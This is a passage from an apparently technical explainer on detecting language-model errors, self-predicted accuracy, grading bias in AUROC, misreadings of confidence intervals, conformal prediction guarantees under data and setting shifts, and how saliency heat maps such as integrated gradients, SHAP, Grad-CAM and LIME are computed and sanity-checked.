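The errors Simhi and colleagues describe would count as semantic illusions, because the model answers correctly when the question is asked without the introduction. A confabulation is not always self-consistent, since a model can give a different wrong answer to each paraphrase of a question.

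Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, using factual questions and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect errors with an uncertainty score. The table shows the average results for these seven under two ways of sorting the errors. The first used only instructions that asked for an answer, while the second included one instruction that also invited the model to say "I don't know".

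| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong responses | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Average uncertainty score | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the detectors | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| **With "I don't know" invited** | | | |
| Share of wrong responses | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Average uncertainty score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
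| Missed by the detectors | 36% | 50% | 31% |

In both cases, the detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often. Inviting the model to say that it didn't know turned most confabulations into expressed uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the remaining errors, which the model asserted despite the invitation.

That 50% applies to a small group, however. Combining the shares with the miss rates suggests that the detectors missed about 35% of all wrong responses under either set of instructions, and that roughly two thirds of the missed errors were semantic illusions, because these were the most common. The seven methods also differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points in their miss rates for the remaining confabulations.

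Kim and colleagues treat a high score for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because they don't count such responses as hallucinations. But it may help a user who wants to find errors. A question belongs to this group if the model hedged on any variation of it, so the model's answer to the original question may have sounded confident. When it did, the detector's warning gives the user new information.

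The best source of information depended on the kind of error. Methods based on the uncertainty a model expresses in words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Methods based on values inside the network detected confabulations better than the other uncertainty methods did. They also detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, however many paraphrases the researchers used for sorting. The comparison includes only four internal methods and two verbal ones, and one method is in both groups, so the results may partly reflect the quality of particular methods.

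### What internal probes add

A probe is a small classifier that uses the values in one of a language model's inner layers to predict whether an answer is right. To train it, engineers run the model on questions with known answers, record these values and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. The probe can then score new answers from a single run of the model.

Tan and colleagues trained probes on the same four models. They also tried giving a model's answer to a second language model, training another probe on the second model's inner values, and combining the two probes' scores.

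| Probe | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| One model, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Two models, same question set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Two models, other question set | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Probes detected self-consistent errors far better than semantic entropy did, even when trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse. The published version of Simhi and colleagues' paper also presents a probe-based method that beats existing ones at detecting confident errors on questions the model can otherwise answer correctly. But probes still do worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. They also need labelled answers and access to the network's internal values, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

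A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's results look less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 science questions wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Their general preferences for certain options would account for about five of those matches.

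The two results are compatible. Ding's figure leaves out the questions that one of the models got right, which are where a second opinion helps. Models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer when choosing from four options than when answering open questions. Disagreement between models is a good reason to check an answer, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between two independent opinions would be.

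Some errors may be hard to detect even from a model's internal values. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that these values mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the result is true. They found one class of false answers whose internal values largely overlapped with those of true answers, so standard detectors failed on them. Detectors could reliably identify another class, whose values formed distinct clusters.

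### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a probe can learn to recognise errors, training the whole model to predict its own accuracy might work better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models this way, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering a question, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

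When the researchers asked the untrained models for a number, the replies were almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from the trained models giving their predictions through a probe instead of in words.

To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. Consistency was high when the model concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong:

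consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities / ln of the number of options)

With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a consistency of 0, and one that gives a single option a probability of 1 has a consistency of 1. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the others has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy. For one Qwen model, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were less familiar, the predictions followed consistency more closely, and the same model's correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.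 It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower.

The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, predictions were closer to consistency when the question was further from the training data.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can estimate its consistency on any question, because consistency depends only on the model's own probabilities. Accuracy also depends on the truth, so the model has to learn from examples which topics it tends to get wrong. This could help explain why a trained confidence score in Kadavath and colleagues' study worked less well on an unfamiliar task.

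Consistency is still a useful guide when a model is usually right, and in this study it carried over to new subjects better than what models learned about their specific weaknesses. But a hospital that trains a model to predict its own accuracy on cardiology questions shouldn't expect it to flag its repeated errors in dermatology. The study covered only small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

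### How grading can distort the results

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right. They often use software that compares each answer with a reference answer, and this software makes mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty score tend to pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any particular score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking of scores becomes unreliable when the score and the grading mistakes both depend on something else, such as answer length.

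One common grading measure, ROUGE-L, compares the words in the answer with those in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets the full score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" contains five extra words and gets 0.29, so software with a pass mark of 0.5 marks this correct answer wrong. An uncertainty score based on an answer's total probability tends to treat longer answers as more uncertain, so it appears to have detected an error even though the answer was correct.

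The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group is long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a score that treats long answers as uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If the software marks every long answer wrong, it accepts only the 50 short right answers and rejects the other 90, 70 of which are long. The score's measured AUROC is then 0.89.

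Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four sets of questions, grading the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the methods depended on how the answers were graded. Scores based only on answer length were competitive when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when a language model judged them. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and language-model judges matched their grades best.

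This length bias affects how far comparisons between scores can be trusted. According to Santilli and colleagues, the semantic entropy study by Farquhar and colleagues used both word overlap and a language-model judge, so some of its comparisons may be biased. Tan and colleagues graded answers with a language model, so length is less likely to explain the large gap they found between consistent and inconsistent errors.

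A language-model judge can introduce its own bias. If the same model produces the uncertainty score and grades the answers, its mistakes can affect both and make the score look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing any judge with human graders before using it on a new task.

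## What does a 90 per cent interval or prediction set guarantee?

An interval beside an AI's output can describe either the whole system or the single case. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test cases right. Its measured accuracy is 85%, but a different 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a large test set, the usual 95% interval is

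accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

which gives 85% plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, or 82.8% to 87.2%. With 10,000 cases the margin would shrink to 0.7 points.

More testing gives a more precise estimate of a program's average error, but it doesn't narrow a prediction interval in the same way. Suppose a program estimates children's bone age with no overall bias, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 years. A test on 100 children would measure its average error to within about 0.12 years, and a test on 10,000 to within about 0.01. But a 90% prediction interval for one child would still be about two years wide, because the errors for individual children would be just as large.

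### How people read confidence intervals

The 95% in a confidence interval describes the method that produces it. If many teams each tested the same classifier on a fresh random sample of 1,000 cases, about 95% of their intervals would contain its true accuracy. Any one of these intervals either contains the true accuracy or doesn't.

Few people read the intervals this way. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) told 120 psychology researchers and 476 students that an experiment had produced a 95% confidence interval for a mean, running from 0.1 to 0.4. They then judged six statements about it, all of them false. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. On average the researchers accepted 3.45 statements, about as many as first-year students who had never studied the subject (3.51). Of the researchers, 59% agreed that the true mean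 had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Hoekstra and colleagues found no relation between researchers' self-rated knowledge of statistics and their answers.

The survey probably overstates how many people hold firm misconceptions. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, point out that participants had to answer every question, so the survey counted guesses as misreadings. They repeated it with two correct statements added. First-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often. Master's students favoured the correct ones, especially once the researchers removed answers the students would rather have left blank. Researchers also dispute whether all six original statements are false. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), Hoekstra's team replied that the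 proposed correct readings only restate the definition of a confidence interval, and that the data contain no evidence that participants had them in mind.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) covers about 12 studies of confidence intervals with over 5,700 participants, all of which found that people had difficulty interpreting them. In the American studies of medical residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% of answers were correct. One common mistake is to expect 95% of repeat results to fall inside the first 95% interval. The true figure is about 83%, because chance affects the repeat as well as the original. If a hospital retested the classifier on another 1,000 cases, it should therefore expect a result outside the first interval of 82.8% to 87.2% about one time in six, even if nothing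 had changed.

Reading "95%" as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value can be badly wrong. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the example of a lost submarine, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length. Each is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them contains the hatch half the time and is a 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the hatch must lie between them, because no bubble can start more than 5 metres from it. If they are 1 metre apart, the interval looks more precise, but the hatch's position is much less certain. It could be anywhere in a 9-metre stretch, and without other information the chance that it lies between the bubbles is only about one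 in nine.

Confidence intervals for accuracy rarely behave so strangely. A Bayesian calculation, unlike a confidence interval, does give a probability for the true value, but with 1,000 test cases and no strong prior opinion it would produce nearly the same range. Users of AI make a more serious mistake if they treat a confidence interval as a prediction interval. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which students often mistook a confidence interval for the range of individual scores. Someone who made this mistake with the bone-age program might think its error for a given child was at most 0.12 years, when errors of half a year would be common.

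Some displays show an interval that is neither kind, such as the fixed margin on Annalise's confidence bar. Another example comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), which reports experiments where people judged, for instance, whether a student would pass a course. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each student's data, ran the classifier on all of them and displayed a 95% confidence interval of the resulting probabilities. This interval shows how sensitive the classifier is to small changes in its input, so it is narrow even when the classifier is wrong about a student, if it is equally wrong about all 100 copies. The researchers checked their intervals against the known outcomes and write that using this method without those outcomes would be "reckless and naive", but a hospital doesn't know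 the outcome when it needs the interval.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn the output of almost any model into an interval or set with guaranteed average coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, start with the split version, which sets some labelled cases aside for calibration. For a classifier and a target of 90%, it works like this:

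1. Train the classifier, or take an existing one.
2. Run it on *n* labelled cases that played no part in the training. Give each case a score that is higher when the true label fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
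4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were true, and keep every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.70, the set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a chest X-ray probabilities of 0.48 for pneumonia, 0.34 for pulmonary oedema, 0.12 for a normal chest and 0.06 for a tumour, the set is "pneumonia or pulmonary oedema". If pneumonia has a probability of 0.93, the set contains only pneumonia.

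For a numerical output, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error among 99 children is 1.0 year, the program gives each new child an interval from 1.0 year below the estimate to 1.0 year above it. An estimate of 10.5 years becomes an interval of 9.5 to 11.5 years. With this score, every child gets an interval of the same width, however clear or blurred the X-ray.

The choice of score also affects what happens to difficult cases. If an X-ray's four possible labels have probabilities of 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, none reaches the threshold of 0.30 and the set is empty. Another common score for a label is the total probability of all the labels ranked above it. The four labels then score 0, 0.28, 0.55 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 keeps all of them. With this score, an uncertain output produces a long list, and the set is never empty because the top label always scores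 0.

The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. When an overconfident network is wrong, it gives the true label a very low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the average guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model. A 90% guarantee is therefore no evidence that the model is good. A user has to look at the size of the sets, since a useless classifier can reach 90% by listing nearly every label.

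For a 90% target, the method needs only nine calibration cases. With eight, the required position is the ninth, which is past the end of the list, so the only safe threshold keeps every label. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and the long-run coverage it gets from its particular set varies more when the set is small. That coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and by about 1 with 999.

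### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent random draws from the same population meet this condition.

If the new case's true label were known, its score could be ranked with the other 99. If all 100 scores differ, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, because nothing distinguishes the new case from the others. The prediction set contains the true label if that label's score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This happens exactly when the score ranks among the lowest 90 of all 100, so the probability is 90%. With a different number of calibration cases, *n*, rounding up can raise the coverage above 90%, but by less than 1 / (*n* + 1).

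The argument holds for any model, however the data are distributed, so it covers neural networks that nobody can analyse mathematically. But it assumes that the new case is like the calibration cases. If the calibration cases come from an emergency department and the new ones from a screening programme, a new score may be more likely to rank near the top, and the guarantee no longer applies.

As with a confidence interval, the 90% applies to the method, not to any particular set it produces. A method with 90% coverage can produce an empty set, which cannot contain the true label, or a set of every possible label, which must contain it.

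### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

A method can have 90% coverage overall and much lower coverage for one group of patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a group with 95% coverage and the other 100 to a group with 45%. The sets contain the truth for 855 patients in the large group and 45 in the small one, or 90% of all patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

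Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but a theorem rules out a useful one. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at almost every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014, and Barber and colleagues restate it.

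The reason is that the data contain no earlier patient with exactly the same measurements. A second world could differ from ours only in a tiny region around the new patient's measurements, where everyone's blood pressure falls by 300 units. If the region is small enough, the calibration data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, and the method would produce the same interval. Since the guarantee has to hold in the second world too, the interval must include 300 at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so the interval must be infinitely long on average. If the method predicts labels instead of numbers, every label must appear in the set at least 90% of the time, however implausible.

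The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur. For example, if a model uses only a patient's sex and age in whole years, a hospital can collect enough cases for each combination. The theorem also doesn't apply if researchers assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Coverage can then approach 90% for each patient as the data grows, but a hospital can't easily tell how close coverage is to 90% with the data it has.

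Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the average coverage to 99%. The misses are then at most 1% of all cases, and even if they all fell in one tenth of the population, that tenth would still have 90% coverage. The intervals would be much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions.

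### Guarantees for chosen groups

Engineers can get better guarantees by choosing groups in advance, such as by scanner or age band, and computing a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. In the example above, the group with 45% coverage would get a higher threshold and larger sets, raising its coverage to 90%. Engineers can also calibrate by true label. A threshold for pneumothorax, computed only from patients who had one, makes the sets include pneumothorax for at least 90% of such patients. This matters when a condition is rare, because sets that usually omit it can still have high coverage overall.

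Small groups remain a problem. If a group has only ten calibration cases, a 90% target requires using the highest of their ten scores as the cutoff, so one unusual case can make the prediction sets for the whole group very large.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, survey several methods that aim for more than average coverage across all patients. A method from Gibbs and colleagues (2025) guarantees coverage for each group in a finite list, and the groups may overlap, as women, smokers and patients over 70 do. Other methods aim for coverage among patients similar to the one being assessed by giving more weight to similar calibration cases, but their guarantees for that patient's exact measurements are only approximate.

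Lee and Ren propose a guarantee that penalises uneven coverage by limiting the root mean square of the miss rates in different neighbourhoods. Ordinary conformal prediction limits only the plain average. In the example of the two groups, the miss rates are 5% for nine tenths of the patients and 55% for the rest. The average is 10%, but the root mean square is 18%, so a limit of 10% would exclude this pattern. The guarantee is exact for any amount of data, though it still allows a high miss rate in a small enough area. In tests where ordinary conformal prediction already covered all kinds of cases evenly, the new intervals were about as wide as the old ones.

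### Removing doubtful claims from generated text

A language model's free-form answer has no fixed list of alternatives from which to build a set. Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 method instead deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text is probably free of errors. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues describe this procedure and try to improve it in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026).

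Software splits each answer into separate claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, and gives each claim an uncertainty score. For every calibration answer, someone then checks which claims are false and notes the lowest score among the false ones. If an answer's false claims score 0.35 and 0.8, keeping only claims that score below 0.35 would remove both.

With 99 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 20th smallest of these limits. The software deletes every claim in a new answer that scores above it. By the earlier ranking argument, there is at least an 80% chance that all the remaining claims are true, provided the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions. A single false claim in the remaining text counts as a failure. If the software deletes everything, the empty answer counts as a success.

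Rubashevskii and colleagues tested this on 300 texts about each of eight kinds of subject, such as cities, films and historical events. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, coverage was close to 80% overall but ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films. It differed from the target by an average of 6.45 percentage points.

The improved method trains a small network that uses a question's wording to predict what threshold suits similar questions. The software divides the uncertainty scores by this prediction and then calibrates as usual on other cases, which preserves the guarantee of average coverage even if the network predicts badly. Coverage then ranged from 78% to 81%, and its average distance from the target fell to 0.85 points. Using a separate threshold for each subject reduced that distance slightly further, to 0.50 points, but requires knowing each question's subject.

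To meet the guarantee, both the original and the improved method deleted about 80% of the true claims along with the false ones, leaving fewer than five claims per answer on average. This is probably mainly because the uncertainty scores separate true claims from false ones poorly. Conformal prediction can set a safe threshold for a weak score, but it can't improve how the score ranks the claims.

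The guarantee also depends on how accurately the claims are labelled true or false. GPT-4o labelled the claims in this study, and the researchers checked only 40 of its labels against human judgements. Agreement was good, and most disagreements involved true claims that GPT-4o had marked false, which would make the filter too strict rather than too lenient.

### Coverage when only the model's settings change

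The guarantee can fail even when the data stay the same. Operators often run a language model at a different temperature from the one used in testing, or store its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Either change alters the model's probabilities, and so the conformal scores calculated from them.

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the prediction set includes every answer that meets a threshold of at least 0.30. The set contains the first two answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With the same threshold, the set now contains only the first answer, so it misses the correct answer if that is the second. The most probable answer is the same at both temperatures, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

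*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effect on eight small language models. The target coverage was 90%, and the 12 settings combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. The table shows average results for models deployed at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. "Different settings" means that calibration used one of the other 11.

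| Task | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

In an unfavourable case on MMLU-Pro, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the right answer only 64% of the time on average, although the models and the questions were the same. Low temperatures caused the largest losses, and coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% over all four temperatures in use. On a fourth task, in which models choose actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Some mismatches raised coverage above 90% but made the sets larger. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule that predicts which mismatches do harm.

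An operator who knows the settings can recalibrate whenever they change, which kept coverage close to 90% in all tests. If the settings may vary unpredictably, the operator can compute a threshold for each possible setting and always use the highest. This restored the target coverage in nearly all model-task combinations but produced larger sets. Calibrating on a mix of cases from all 12 settings was not enough, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%.

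### Repairs for changed data

When the mix of cases changes, engineers can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 80% of a hospital's calibration X-rays come from a fixed scanner and 20% from a portable one, but a new ward uses each for half its patients. Each portable image gets a weight of 2.5 (0.5 / 0.2) and each fixed-scanner image a weight of 0.625 (0.5 / 0.8). The threshold becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with some weight reserved for the new case. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between images and diseases is the same in both places.

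Finding the right weights for text is much harder than counting scanners. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. A calibration question that the classifier could easily mistake for a new one gets a high weight. The method needs a batch of the new questions but not their answers.

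They tested it on 16 open language models with multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, which gives 272 combinations. With ordinary conformal prediction and a target of 90%, coverage fell well below the target in some combinations for every model, and below 90% in more than half the combinations for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models and helped most where ordinary coverage had been worst. It also made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

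The repaired method no longer guarantees 90% coverage. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a gap that depends on how much the conformal scores of the new questions differ from those of the calibration questions. Measuring this gap would require the answers to the new questions. If a model is much worse at law than at history, for example, giving more weight to the history questions that sound most like legal ones may not be enough to keep coverage close to 90%.

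If the true answers become known soon after each prediction, the software can instead adjust the threshold as it goes, as in a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. For a 90% target, the software might raise the threshold by 0.009 after each miss and lower it by 0.001 after each success. The threshold stays level only when there are nine successes for every miss, so the long-run coverage approaches 90% however the data change. This is again an average, now over time. After a sudden change, the sets may miss repeatedly until the threshold catches up, and oversized sets later can offset those misses in the average.

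## How is a heat map computed, and does it show what the model used?

A faithful heat map shows what the model's output depended on. The main methods measure this dependence in different ways, but most give each pixel or region a number, called its attribution, which software turns into a colour.

### Gradients

The simplest method measures how much the score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate this for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. If *S* is the label's logit and x_i the brightness of pixel *i*, then

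attribution of pixel i = |∂S / ∂x_i|

One method of computing a heat map treats a network as roughly linear close to a given image, meaning that it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient gives these weights. For colour images, the method takes the largest value among each pixel's colour channels.

A linear model with two inputs shows what the weights leave out. If the model is S = 3x_1 + x_2 and the inputs are x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 6, the score S is 9.

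| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 6 |

Input 1 is three times as important as input 2 when measured by the gradient, because raising input 1 by 1 adds 3 to the score and raising input 2 by 1 adds only 1. It is half as important when measured by gradient times input, another common method, because setting input 1 to 0 removes 3 from the score and setting input 2 to 0 removes 6. Both results are correct, since the gradient shows where a small change would have the most effect, while gradient times input shows how much each input contributes to the present score, compared with an input of 0.

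This difference matters for a pneumothorax, because air looks dark on an X-ray. If 0 stands for black, gradient times input gives a black pixel an attribution of 0 however much weight the classifier puts on it.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient for an input can be 0 even when the output depends entirely on that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

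Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

attribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

Here *F* is the model's output. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For a real network, software approximates the average by calculating the gradient 20 to 300 times.

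The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

The baseline stands for an absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. In the linear example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and 6, the same as gradient times input. A grey baseline of (3, 3) gives 3 × (1 − 3) = −6 and 1 × (6 − 3) = 3. These add up to −3, which is the image's score of 9 minus the baseline's score of 12. Changing only the baseline has made input 1 count against the label.

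Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

### SHAP

SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs start at baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time. The attribution of input *i*, its Shapley value, is

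average over all orders of (output just after switching i − output just before)

As with integrated gradients, the attributions are complete. They add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, typically the model's average output, according to *The Explanation Game* (2019).

Shapley values and integrated gradients can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 0 and 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 in the actual case. If input 1 is changed from its baseline value first, the output stays at 0, and changing input 2 then raises it to 1, so input 2 gets the credit. In the opposite order, input 1 gets the credit. Shapley values average the two orders and give each input 0.5. Integrated gradients gives input 1 all the credit, because input 1 is the smaller input all along the straight path from the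 baseline to the actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Even a 100-by-100-pixel image has far too many pixel orders to try them all. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes common approximations, such as sampling some combinations of inputs or fitting a weighted linear regression. Another difficulty is that an image with half its pixels switched to a baseline may be unlike any image in the network's training data.

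### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses an inner layer of the network instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map A_k a weight and add the maps together:

weight α_k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A_k

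heat map = max(0, α_1 A_1 + … + α_K A_K)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 3 and 1, the heat map shows 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where their values are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with 0. The heat map therefore shows only evidence for the label.

Two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used had grids of 14 by 14, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A map this coarse can't trace a hairline fracture. For finer detail, they multiply the map by the result of Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, and call the combination Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping, whose maps are directly tied to the class score.

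### LIME

LIME works without any access to the inside of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps for images:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each.
3. Fit a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output *f* from which patches are visible.
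4. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights.

The fit minimises

sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. LIME also limits how many patches can have a weight, to keep the explanation readable.

For an image with two patches, A and B, a classifier might give a label a score of 0.9 when both are visible, 0.4 with A greyed out, 0.8 with B greyed out and 0.3 with both greyed out. The linear model 0.3 + 0.5*a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a grey one, fits all four results exactly. LIME would highlight A because it has the larger weight.

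A linear model rarely fits a real classifier this well. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. But software can measure how well *g* fits the copies and show this to the user. They also note that patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image.

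### Testing maps on randomised networks

For years, researchers judged heat maps mostly by how sensible they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

In the weight test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. In a separate version, they randomised only one layer at a time. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially when the weights are randomised. The researchers used a network trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by eye and with measures such as rank correlation.

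The label test compares heat maps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. The second network could do so only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that reflects the real relation between images and labels should differ between the two networks.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the weight test, their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation map changed but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, so an observer could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

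For integrated gradients and gradient times input, randomising the top layers soon made the signs of the attributions unrelated to the original ones, but their sizes remained similar. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Software that displays only the size of each attribution would hide the change in sign.

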